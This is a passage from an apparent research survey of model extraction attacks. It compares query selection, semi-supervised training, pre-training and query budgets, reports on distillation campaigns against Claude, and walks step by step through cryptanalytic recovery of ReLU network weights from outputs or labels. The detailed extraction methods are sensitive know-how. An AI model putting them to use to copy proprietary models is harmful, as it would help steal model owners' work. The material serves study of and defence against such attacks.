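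Wang and colleagues then removed one ranking at a time. Average fidelity hardly changed without the diversity ranking, but removing the entropy ranking lowered it to 65.1% on DBLP, nearly nine points below random choice. It also fell below random choice on Coauthor-Physics and Amazon-Computer. A selection rule can therefore do worse than random choice if it concentrates on the wrong items, and the attacker has no labelled test set from the target's own data to reveal the mistake.

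Ranking these attacks would be unreliable because their targets, pools and training differ. *SoK* does not rank methods across papers for this reason. Oliynyk (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, proposed a common framework for comparing attacks on image classifiers.

Selection plays a smaller part in recent work on copying language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks at equal budgets. Four take their queries from the start of the same fixed list, so they differ in how they train on the answers, not in their queries. The other two construct their own queries.

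## The case that data and training matter more than the choice of queries

Besides choosing queries well, an attacker with a fixed number of them can improve the copy by training on inputs they never queried, or by starting from a network already trained on a large public data set. On image classifiers, both methods have raised accuracy far more than active selection usually does, at least when the attacker has images like those the target was built for. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with copies made from only 250 answers.

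### Training on images without answers

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Jagielski and colleagues used a method called MixMatch, which turns the copy's own predictions into labels for the images the attacker hasn't queried:

1. Make several altered versions of an unlabelled image, for instance by shifting or flipping it, and average the copy's predictions for them.
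2. Sharpen the average so that the likeliest class gets more of the probability, and use the result as the image's label.
3. Blend random pairs of images, along with their labels, and train the copy on the blends.

Suppose the copy gives two versions of an image the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Their average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A common way to sharpen it is to square each number and rescale, which gives a guessed label of (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). Some guessed labels are wrong. But a shifted image should keep its label, so training moves the copy's boundary away from places where many images lie. A single true label can then be enough to classify a whole group of similar images.

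The targets classified images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with 97.36% accuracy and from CIFAR-10 with 95.75%. The attacker had the targets' training images, 73,257 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, but none of the labels. Each query returned the target's class probabilities. The table gives the accuracy of the copies.

| Data set | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
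|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

Fidelity exceeded accuracy by less than one point in every case. On both data sets, MixMatch with 250 queries did better than ordinary training with 4,000, so using unlabelled images cut the number of queries needed by more than 15/16. Active selection in ActiveThief usually cut it by between a tenth and a third.

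None of this gain came from adaptive selection, since no answer influenced which image the attacker queried next. Jagielski and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, because an attacker could actively choose which 250 images to query and still train on the rest.

However, this attacker had a large advantage in holding the exact images the target had learned from. ActiveThief drew its queries from pictures unrelated to the target's task. In Army of Thieves, a semi-supervised step using ImageNet pictures made little difference to fidelity. That attack already had many more answers to learn from, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that unlabelled images help much less when they come from a different source than the target's training data.

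The gain was also much smaller on a harder task. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a network with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images, that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attacker queried a tenth of ImageNet's training images, about 130,000 according to the paper and 140,000 according to the conference slides. Instead of using MixMatch, the attacker showed the copy every image in four orientations and trained it to predict the rotation as well as the class. Predicting the rotation needs no label, so the copy could also learn from the unqueried images.

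| Labels for the queried tenth | Without rotation task | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own labels | 83.50% | 85.10% |
| The target's answers | 84.81% | 86.17% |

These figures are top-5 accuracies (the share of images whose true class is among the copy's five most likely classes) for a copy with 200 layers. The improvement reported in the slides, from 83.5% to 86.17%, combines two changes. Replacing ImageNet's labels with the target's answers added 1.31 points, and the rotation task added the other 1.36. For a smaller copy with 50 layers, the rotation task added only 0.05 points once the attacker had the target's answers. Querying all 1.3 million images helped the larger copy much more than the unlabelled images did, raising its accuracy to 94.26%.

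### How training randomness limits fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues also argue that no learned copy can match its target perfectly. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Even when both are fixed, graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training. If two copies trained on the same answers label an input differently, at least one of those labels is due to chance and gives the attacker no information about the target.

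To measure the effect, they trained ten copies on Fashion-MNIST under each of several conditions.

| Test inputs | Different starting weights and data order | Same starting weights and data order |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Uniform random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

They conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a reason to recover a network's weights directly instead of training a copy.

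The paper's text describes the percentages as agreement among the ten copies, but the table's caption describes them as agreement with the target. If the caption is right, randomness may not be the only cause of the disagreement, because the target would have learned from the data set's labels and the copies from the target's answers, which can differ from those labels.

An attacker can also remove part of the limit by taking a vote among many copies, which averages out the randomness in their own training but not in the target's. Suppose that, for some doubtful image, 70% of training runs produce a network that labels it "shirt" and 30% produce one that labels it "coat". Two independent runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A vote among many copies almost always gives "shirt", which matches the target 70% of the time. This may partly explain why the vote of five networks in Army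 of Thieves had higher fidelity than a single network.

More queries could help too. The ten copies all learned from the same labelled images, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the attacker made more queries near the target's boundary, where the doubtful inputs are. The results support a limit for copies trained on one fixed data set, but not for learning in general.

The 93.4% figure is also specific to its task. One of the MixMatch copies of the SVHN target reached 97.61% fidelity. *Attackers Can Do Better* attributes the variation to the target's mistakes. For a CIFAR-10 target with 93.61% accuracy, the best copy of the same design matched the target's label on 98.44% of the images the target classified correctly but only 21.13% of those it got wrong, which works out to an overall fidelity of 93.50%. A more accurate target is therefore easier to copy, and one with 97.14%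 accuracy yielded a copy with 96.84% fidelity.

*Attackers Can Do Better* calls the target's accuracy a limiting factor for fidelity. The target's accuracy is a close guide to the fidelity a copy will reach, though a copy's fidelity can slightly exceed it. In the same experiments, one copy agreed with its target on 91.95% of the test images, although the target classified only 91.76% correctly.

### What the target saves an attacker who has the data

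If the accuracy of a copy depends mostly on unlabelled data, an attacker who already has that data may have little reason to query the target. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy and on a classifier with 83.64% accuracy that decides whether one sentence follows from another. They gave the attacker a random part of the target's training data and let the attacker query the target on it.

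| Share of training data | Accuracy of copy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of copy, language task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |

They then filled up the attacker's budget with queries from other sources, such as images of house numbers for CIFAR-10 and Wikipedia sentences for the language task. For an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, these extra queries improved performance by up to 50%. For an attacker with half the data, the improvement was at most 1.4%.

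The extra queries help only if the target's answers on unrelated inputs reveal something about its behaviour on relevant ones. To check this, Shafran and colleagues altered each target to give plausible but false answers when its confidence was low. Most copies were then about as accurate as a copy trained without the extra queries, or less accurate. The effect was weaker on the language task, where Wikipedia sentences resemble the real inputs closely enough for the target to answer many of them confidently.

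A further experiment compared three sources of labels for the same data: the target's full probabilities, its predicted classes, and the true labels from the data set. The copies were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. Probabilities helped mainly attackers with very little relevant data. They raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24% for an attacker who had 1% of the CIFAR-10 data and filled the rest of the budget with random images, but by only 1.25 points for one who had 10%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that for an attacker with enough relevant data, the target is only a way to get labels, and not necessarily the cheapest one.

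In their cost comparison, an attack is worthwhile only if it costs less than an honest developer would pay for labelled data. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 at Google's rates or $2,400 at Amazon's, and they treat collecting the images as practically free.

- Data-free model extraction (DFME), an attack that needs no real images, trains a second network to construct inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. It uses 20 million queries, so it breaks even with Amazon's labelling only if a query costs less than $0.00012.
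- An attacker with 3,000 relevant images and no other queries could pay up to $0.80 per answer.

DFME is highly adaptive, choosing each batch of queries to expose the copy's errors. Without relevant data, it still needed hundreds of times as many queries as there were images in the training set.

The $0.80 figure makes the attack with 3,000 images look better than it is, because it compares the price of a complete data set with the price of a copy made from 5% of the data. Even with 10%, the copy was 16 points less accurate than the target.

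The target's labels can also be much cheaper than the comparison suggests. At the price of $0.0001 per query that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used, labels for 3,000 images cost $0.30, while human labels would cost $120 at Amazon's rate. The target's labels may give the attacker no more information than a human labeller's would, but they cost a four-hundredth as much. The argument that extraction saves little is therefore convincing for data-free attacks and for tasks where collecting the data is the main expense, but weaker where data is plentiful and labels are expensive. Shafran and colleagues themselves mention medical data as a case where there may be no cheaper source of labels.

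### Pre-training, architecture, data and budget compared

*Attackers Can Do Better* varied several of these factors on the same targets, so their effects can be compared. The targets classified CIFAR-10 images and returned only labels. The attacker trained either SimpleNet, a small network that started from random weights, or one of two larger networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, that started from weights trained on ImageNet. The queries came from CIFAR-10, from CINIC-10 (a harder dataset with the same ten classes), or from an image generator.

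The table shows how each change affected fidelity when the target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The first two rows use CIFAR-10 images, and the others use a pre-trained ResNet-18 as the copy. "Best strategy" means the best result from active selection, adversarial changes to the images, or both.

| Change | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained ResNet-18 instead of untrained SimpleNet | +31.5 points | +10.0 points |
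| Pre-trained ResNet-34 instead of pre-trained ResNet-18 | −3.8 | −0.5 |
| CINIC-10 images instead of artificial ones | +5.2 | +11.3 |
| CIFAR-10 images instead of CINIC-10 | +11.0 | +6.3 |
| Best strategy instead of random choice, CIFAR-10 images | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Best strategy instead of random choice, CINIC-10 images | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Best strategy instead of random choice, artificial images | +1.9 | +5.2 |

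**Pre-training.** The first row changes both the architecture and the starting weights, so it does not isolate pre-training. But when SimpleNet was trained on the full data as a target, it reached 91.76% accuracy, only about two points below a ResNet-34 that also started from random weights. Most of the 31.5-point gap with 1,000 queries therefore probably comes from pre-training. The gap shrank to two points by 45,000 queries. Oliynyk's review of the threat models in 47 papers on copying image classifiers lists pre-trained models as an advantage that earlier work had overlooked.

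Pre-training the target also matters. When SimpleNet learned from 45,000 artificial images, its fidelity was 68% to a target trained from scratch and 51% to a pre-trained target of the same design.

The larger pre-trained network did not always make the better copy. ResNet-18 did better with 1,000 queries, even when the target was a ResNet-34, while ResNet-34 did better with 45,000. An attacker therefore gains little from knowing the target's architecture and would do better to choose a network that suits the amount of data.

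The choice of data made a large difference. With ResNet-18, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 82.5% fidelity, while 45,000 artificial images gave 77.3%. Tests on artificial images also overestimated how well the copy matched the target. A copy that matched it on more than 90% of held-out artificial images did so on only 66% to 77% of real ones. With CINIC-10, the attacker's own tests underestimated the copy.

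**Query budget.** Increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 45,000 added 10.9 points with CIFAR-10 images, 18.2 with CINIC-10 images and 11.0 with artificial images. For real images, these gains are many times what the best query strategy added at any budget.

Artificial images are the exception to the general pattern. A copy trained on 10,000 actively chosen images reached 78.6% fidelity, more than one trained on all 45,000. When the data is poor, it can apparently be better to leave most of it out. But results on these images were erratic. For the pre-trained target, fidelity with randomly chosen images fell from 72.1% to 69.2% as the budget rose from 5,000 to 20,000, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

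### Deep active learning against random choice

Outside security, researchers have tested active selection on deep networks for years, using labels from people instead of a target model, with mixed results. *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) cites earlier studies in which random selection did as well as most complex strategies. Shafran and colleagues cite more favourable results on CIFAR-10, with improvements of up to 7% when a twentieth of the data is labelled and up to 5% when a tenth is labelled.

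The number of labels available explains some of this disagreement. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) describes the cold-start problem, in which a model trained on very few labels estimates its own uncertainty unreliably and so selects poor examples. *Attackers Can Do Better* found the same pattern in extraction. On artificial images, active selection helped and hurt about equally often with 1,000 or 5,000 queries, but with 10,000 it raised fidelity by three to five points for all three targets. But a learner who can label the whole pool has nothing to select. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, reports that selection may also do no better than random selection when batches are large or when the pool differs from the data the model will be used on later. Both conditions apply to an attacker who queries unrelated public images in batches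 of 2,000.

Pre-trained features can make selection more accurate, because a copy that already represents images or text well has a better basis for ranking them. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) finds that the success of a query strategy on text depends on the quality of the language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text. But good features also make random queries more effective, so selection adds less, as with Marich's pre-trained copy.

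The number of repeated runs may matter most. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* reports that the performance of random choice varies by as much as 13% between studies that use the same data and settings, and it sets repeated random baselines as the minimum standard. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, and selection truly adds two points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so selection would appear worse than random choice about a quarter of the time. Averaging eight runs of each reduces that chance to about 2%. Most reported gains from selection in extraction are of this size, and many seem to rest on single runs.

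### Where selection may still help

Active selection does have some successes in well-controlled experiments. *Smart Cuts* (2025) trained a model to find security flaws in source code and repeated the random baseline five times. Choosing examples by the model's uncertainty clearly beat random choice. Removing hard-to-learn examples as well usually improved the result further. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) selected training data for a model that scores the individual steps of a solution. To test whether the quality of the data pool explained its results, it compared 256,000 selected examples with the same number drawn at random from a pool of more than a million. The selected examples gave consistently better results.

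The cold-start problem affects selection rules that rely on the copy's own predictions, but other rules can still work at small budgets. CEGA, which beat random choice on small budgets, starts with a graph's most central nodes, which can be found without labels. An attacker with pre-trained features could similarly pick a varied first batch before training anything.

The choice of queries may also matter when a class is rare. If a class makes up 0.1% of the attacker's pool, a random sample of 1,000 queries contains one member of it on average, and none 37% of the time. When the sample contains none, semi-supervised training cannot easily help, because there is no label to spread to similar images. A rule that looks for inputs unlike those already labelled is more likely to find the class. Finding it would barely change the copy's overall accuracy, but the rare class may be the one the attacker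 cares about, such as fraud or a particular kind of spam. The code-security result fits this argument, since flawed code is usually the minority, but does not test it directly.

### Query counts in the distillation of language models

Recent attacks on language models suggest that the number of queries does not always limit an attacker. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, and AI companies use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak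 of nearly three million a day. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for other companies, including more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot and 12.1 million in 14 days for DeepSeek. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Keeping access seems to have been the harder problem. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. The laboratories also worked on processing the answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter from OpenAI that describes a shift towards pipelines combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and preference training. These campaigns sought general abilities from long written answers,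 so their query counts are little guide to how many labels a classifier requires. But a company that can send millions of queries a day has less reason to choose each one carefully, except to avoid detection.

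## The case for solving a network's weights instead of learning them

Randomness in training limits how closely a learned copy can match its target. An attacker with millions of queries can avoid this limit by calculating the target's weights from its answers instead of training a copy. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov developed this approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, where they compare a network to a cipher whose secret key is the weights. The attacker chooses inputs and studies the outputs, as in an attack on a cipher. Unlike ciphers, which cryptographers have spent decades designing to withstand such attacks, networks are mostly trained for accuracy.

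The attack uses the kinks in a ReLU network's output, where a hidden unit switches on or off and the slope changes by an amount that depends on the unit's weights. In the original version, the attacker knows how many layers and units the target has, can submit any input, and receives the raw output at 64-bit precision.

### A network with two hidden units

Suppose the target computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(3 − x₁ − 2x₂),

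and the attacker knows only that it has two inputs, two hidden units and one output.

The attacker first looks for kinks along a line, such as the one from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Pairs of nearby queries give the slope at each end, which is −1 on the left and 2 on the right, so there is a kink between them. At the midpoint the slope is 1, so each half contains a kink. In the left half, the two straight pieces are 3 − x₁ and x₁ + 1, which meet at x₁ = 1. A query there returns 2, the value both formulas give, which confirms the kink. The same calculation in the right half finds the other kink at x₁ = 3.

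At (3, 0), the attacker measures the slopes along x₁ and x₂ just before and just after the kink. The slopes are 1 and 0 before it, and both are 2 after it. The other hidden unit contributes equally to both measurements, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts them. The differences, 1 and 2, are therefore proportional to the weights of the unit that switched. Its input is zero at the kink, so the unit computes some multiple of x₁ + 2x₂ − 3. At (1, 0), the differences are 2 and 2, which gives a multiple of x₁ + x₂ − 1.

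Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive constant does not matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. Their sign does matter, but it cannot be determined from the kink, because ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) differ only by the linear function u and so bend by the same amount in the same place.

To find the sign of x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, the attacker compares the target's outputs at (3, 0), where the expression is 0, at (2, 1), where it is 1, and at (4, −1), where it is −1. The other unit has the same value at all three inputs. The target returns 4 at (3, 0), 4 at (2, 1) and 5 at (4, −1). The output stays the same when the expression rises, so the real unit must be off there, and the attacker reverses the sign to get 3 − x₁ − 2x₂. The same test shows that x₁ + x₂ − 1 already has the right sign. The output is now a linear function of two known quantities, so the attacker can solve for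 the remaining weights from answers already received.

### From one hidden layer to several

Milli and colleagues described this method for one hidden layer in 2019, but their attacker received the slopes directly. Jagielski and colleagues then estimated the slopes from ordinary outputs, which made the attack practical. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the attack to deeper networks by recovering one layer at a time. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat the second layer as if it were the first.

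A search along a line finds kinks from every layer. The attacker runs the first-layer calculation on all of them and keeps the weights that come up repeatedly, assuming that kinks from deeper layers give inconsistent results. In deeper layers, each kink reveals only some of a unit's weights, because on average half the units in the previous layer are off. The attacker combines partial results whose shared entries are proportional. For example, (2, 4, ?, 6) and (1, 2, 5, ?) combine into (1, 2, 5, 3).

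Rounding errors can also grow from one layer to the next. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could be enough to make the third unrecoverable. The attack therefore refines each layer's weights before recovering the next.

The table compares the results with those of earlier attacks, by Jagielski and colleagues for the first two networks and by Rolnick and Kording for the next two. A network written 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and one output.

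| Network | Parameters | Earlier attack: queries | Earlier attack: largest output error | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov: queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 301,000 | 23 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 34 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 4.2 million | 0.09 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 34 million | failed | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
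| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | – | – | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | – | – | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The 100-fold reduction in queries over prior work claimed in the paper's abstract applies only to networks with two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the new attack used two to two and a half times as many queries as the old one but was far more precise. Copying the largest network took about 30 queries per parameter. At $0.0001 per query, a practically exact copy would cost about $300.

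### Signs in polynomial time

The sign test in the two-unit example needs inputs that change one hidden unit and leave the others unchanged. Such inputs may not exist when a layer has more units than the attacker can control independently through the earlier layers. In that case, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs. For 256 units there are 2²⁵⁶ combinations, too many to compute even though the number of queries stayed manageable.

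*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced this search with a test called the neuron wiggle. At a kink, the attacker makes a small change to the input that affects the chosen unit as much as possible and the others as little as possible, then makes the opposite change. One change turns the unit on and its effect passes through to the output, while the other turns the unit off and the ReLU blocks its effect. The larger change in output therefore usually marks the "on" side. Other units can obscure the difference, so the attack combines the results from 200 kinks per unit.

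They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding all the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, which is good evidence that the method can recover signs. However, the experiment started from weights that were already correct except for their signs, so it did not extract the network from queries alone or measure how many queries that would take.

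### Failures in deeper layers

Foerster and colleagues later found that the main obstacle was recovering the weights themselves. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, their attack recovered the first three layers, but after 36 hours it had found only six units of the fourth. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues traced the failure to two faults in the original method.

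One fault is that the attacker may have too few equations. If only two first-layer units are on at some kink, everything deeper in the network depends on two numbers there. An attacker solving for three weights of a third-layer unit then has only two independent equations, and the original method returned wrong weights. Such a kink still narrows down the possible weights, so Liu and colleagues intersect the sets of weights allowed by two kinks of the same unit. In the fourth layer of a network with eight units per layer, this let them use at least 90% of the relevant kinks, up from about 6%.

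The original method also accepted units from the wrong layer, because it wrongly assumed that kinks from deeper layers would never give matching results. Two such kinks give the same false weights if the units in between are in the same on-or-off state at both, because the layers in between then act as one fixed linear map. To detect these units, Liu and colleagues calculate where a candidate's boundary should cross the boundaries of units they have already recovered, and query the target at those points. If the real boundary does not pass through them, an unrecovered unit must have bent it, so the candidate belongs to a deeper layer.

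They also combined the wiggle with systems of equations to determine uncertain signs. On the CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million parameters, again starting from known weights, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong within their budget, and the combination got none wrong.

With these repairs, Liu and colleagues ran the whole attack on three networks with eight hidden layers.

| Training data | Units per hidden layer | Queries | Relevant weights recovered | Inputs unaffected by missing weights |
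|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 930 million | 99.9% | 73% |
| MNIST | 8 | 300 million | 99.7% | 75% |
| MNIST | 16 | 590 million | stopped at layer 7 | – |

The percentage of weights recovered overstates how good the copies are. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, so about 98% of its weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. A few missing weights deeper in the network affected more than a quarter of inputs. The inputs were random points with coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, few of which would resemble a photograph, so the figures do not measure how often the copy would be right on real images.

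The number of queries per weight also rose sharply with depth, from 30 for the network with one hidden layer of 128 units to about 37,000 for the CIFAR-10 network. At $0.0001 per query, the attack on the CIFAR-10 network would have cost about $93,000.

### Copying from labels alone

These attacks need numerical outputs, though class probabilities work as well as logits because the rescaling preserves the kinks. An attacker who gets only labels can see only where the predicted class changes. This boundary is also made of flat pieces, and it bends where a hidden unit switches on or off.

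Suppose the two-unit network above labels an input positive when f exceeds 5. When both units are on, f equals x₁ + 1, so the boundary is the line x₁ = 4. When only the first unit is on, f equals 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, so the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 3.5. The two lines meet at (4, −0.5), where 3 − x₁ − 2x₂ is zero. An attacker who follows the boundary until it bends therefore finds a point where the second unit switches.

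Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024, but it needed exponential computing time and applied only to limited models. In 2025, Carlini and others published a method that they argued was polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, describe how it works:

1. Find two inputs with different labels and use binary search between them to reach the boundary.
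2. Follow the boundary in a straight line until it bends.
3. On each side of the bend, find the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This takes one binary search for each input feature.
4. Group the bends that the same unit caused, and calculate the unit's weights up to scale and sign from the group.
5. Find the sign, remove the layer, and repeat for the next one.

Because of step 3, each bend takes roughly 47,000 labels when there are 784 features and each search uses about 30 labels. An attack on a network with six hidden layers of 16 units each would need more than 200 million labels if it used 50 bends per unit.

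### Units that almost never switch off

The 2025 attack assumes that the attacker can find bends for every unit. Ito and colleagues tested this assumption on trained networks with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer, using random Gaussian inputs. In the deeper layers, some units were on for almost every input and others were off for almost every input. The most extreme units switched exponentially less often with depth, and their bends became proportionally rarer. If a unit switches off for one input in a billion, the attacker needs about a billion random inputs to find one that switches it off.

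A unit that is always off contributes nothing, so the attacker can leave it out. But a unit that is always on, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, affects everything after it. When they left out one persistent unit in the ninth layer, the weights they recovered for the tenth were wrong. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off. An attacker who waits for such a unit to switch may therefore need exponentially many queries. Ito and colleagues measured this trend on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks but did not prove it for trained networks in general.

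They also found a way to work around persistent units. A persistent unit is always on, so it behaves as if it had no ReLU, and its output is a linear function of the layer before. If that output is w·z + b and a unit in the next layer multiplies it by 3, the result is 3w·z + 3b. The attacker can recover the combined weights 3w from the bends caused by the next layer's unit, without seeing the persistent unit switch. With several persistent units, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the output. In a layer with 13 persistent units, the recovered mixtures were accurate to an angle of about 10⁻⁸ radians.

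The resulting copy can be wrong only when one of these units leaves its usual state. If each of 13 units does so for at most one input in a million, the copy is wrong on at most 13 inputs in a million. The exponential effort is therefore a serious obstacle to making an exact copy, but not to making one that is allowed a small error. Ito and colleagues assumed that the attacker could locate bends without numerical error, which is impossible in a real attack.

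In their next paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) put the whole label-only attack into practice. They first replaced the sign test. The 2025 method had to walk along the boundary from hundreds of bends, and it had been tested on trained networks only with access to their internal values. A later demonstration without that access used an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

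The new test makes no additional queries. It uses the angle between a unit's weights and the perpendicular to the boundary. This angle varies more from bend to bend on the side where the unit is on. With 50 bends per unit, the test correctly identified 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units.

The full attack copied MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. Every copy gave the same label as its target on more than 98% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs. Pal and colleagues found that their image classifiers gave most noise images the same few labels, so high agreement may be easier to achieve on noise than on digits.

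### Unknown architectures and convolutional networks

Nearly all of these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers and units the target has. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for fully connected networks that return raw outputs. The attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each unit that does not exist. Another version uses the sign test from the two-unit example. Exactly one of the two changes leaves the output the same if the guess is correct, and neither does if it is too low.

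Hiding the architecture gave little protection. On the 40-20-10-10-1 network, the sign-based attack used about 280,000 queries, slightly fewer than the original attack used when told the architecture. The largest network in the published results, a 784-64-64-10 digit classifier with about 55,000 parameters, took 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes to extract. In three of the tests of the other version, Shen and colleagues supplied the correct signs, so those runs were not complete attacks.

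Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at many positions in an image, and an attacker can also work out their architecture from which of the recovered weights are zero. Each unit depends on only a small patch of its input, so the weights recovered at a kink are zero outside that patch. The patch's width gives the size of the filter, and the spacing between patches gives the distance the filter moves at each step. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this to recover architectures exactly, both from raw outputs and from labels. Its main targets had two convolutional layers followed by one or two fully connected ones. Extracting the smaller target from raw outputs took about 1.5 million queries, of which 214,000 were enough to find the architecture.

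### How far the proofs reach

Proofs that a query learner will succeed cover much shallower networks than the experiments do. Even with one hidden layer, the proofs have to exclude certain combinations of weights. For example, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) equals u, which has no kink, so a search for kinks would find neither unit. Milli and colleagues required the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so there could be no more hidden units than inputs. Daniely and Granot, in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (2023), relaxed this to a general-position condition, which rules out only exceptional choices of weights. According to Shen and colleagues, the one-hidden-layer algorithm also works when the number of units is unknown.

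Daniely and Granot give a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with two hidden layers (the three layers in their title include the output layer). It works for a large class of these networks but not all of them, including most whose first hidden layer has fewer units than both the input and the second hidden layer. Like the one-hidden-layer results, it needs the network's numerical output.

For deeper networks, the claim that extraction takes polynomial time assumes that every unit in a trained network switches often enough for the attacker to find it, and that the equations have unique solutions. Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, like most in cryptanalysis, is a heuristic that can fail in unlucky cases. The later work on rank and persistent units showed that some of these cases are common in deep networks. Some assumption is unavoidable, because there are networks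 that no query strategy can learn efficiently.

### Recovered networks and deployed ones

The largest of these fully extracted networks by parameter count is still the one from 2020, which has 100,480 parameters and a single hidden layer. The ImageNet classifier that Jagielski and colleagues copied by training had 193 million, about 1,900 times as many. Even at 30 queries per parameter, solving for its weights would take almost six billion queries, and the results for deeper networks suggest it would take far more.

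Limited numerical precision is another barrier. Many deployed networks use 16-bit arithmetic, in which numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.004 apart. At the kink (3, 0), the example network returns 4. Increasing x₁ by 0.001 should raise the output by 0.002, but rounding can hide a change that small. A larger step would be visible, but in a big network it would probably cross several kinks at once. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives size and precision as the reasons these attacks do not apply to its 16-bit convolutional models.

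Deep layers can be hard to recover even with much richer access. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their attack the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. In eight runs on their largest artificial network, the attack recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer when the network used ReLU, but 51 to 57 when it used Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. This is probably because a Leaky ReLU unit is never completely off, so it always passes on some information.

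A separate line of work on Transformers, the architecture behind language models, targets the output layer instead of the internal weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks one internal component, the feed-forward block, but in isolation from the rest of the network.

### Adaptive queries and algebra

Chandrasekaran and colleagues would count these attacks as query synthesis. The queries must be adaptive because an attacker cannot measure the slopes around a kink before finding it, or recover the second layer before knowing the first. The attacks find a kink or a boundary by binary search, the same method used to learn thresholds and halfspaces with few queries.

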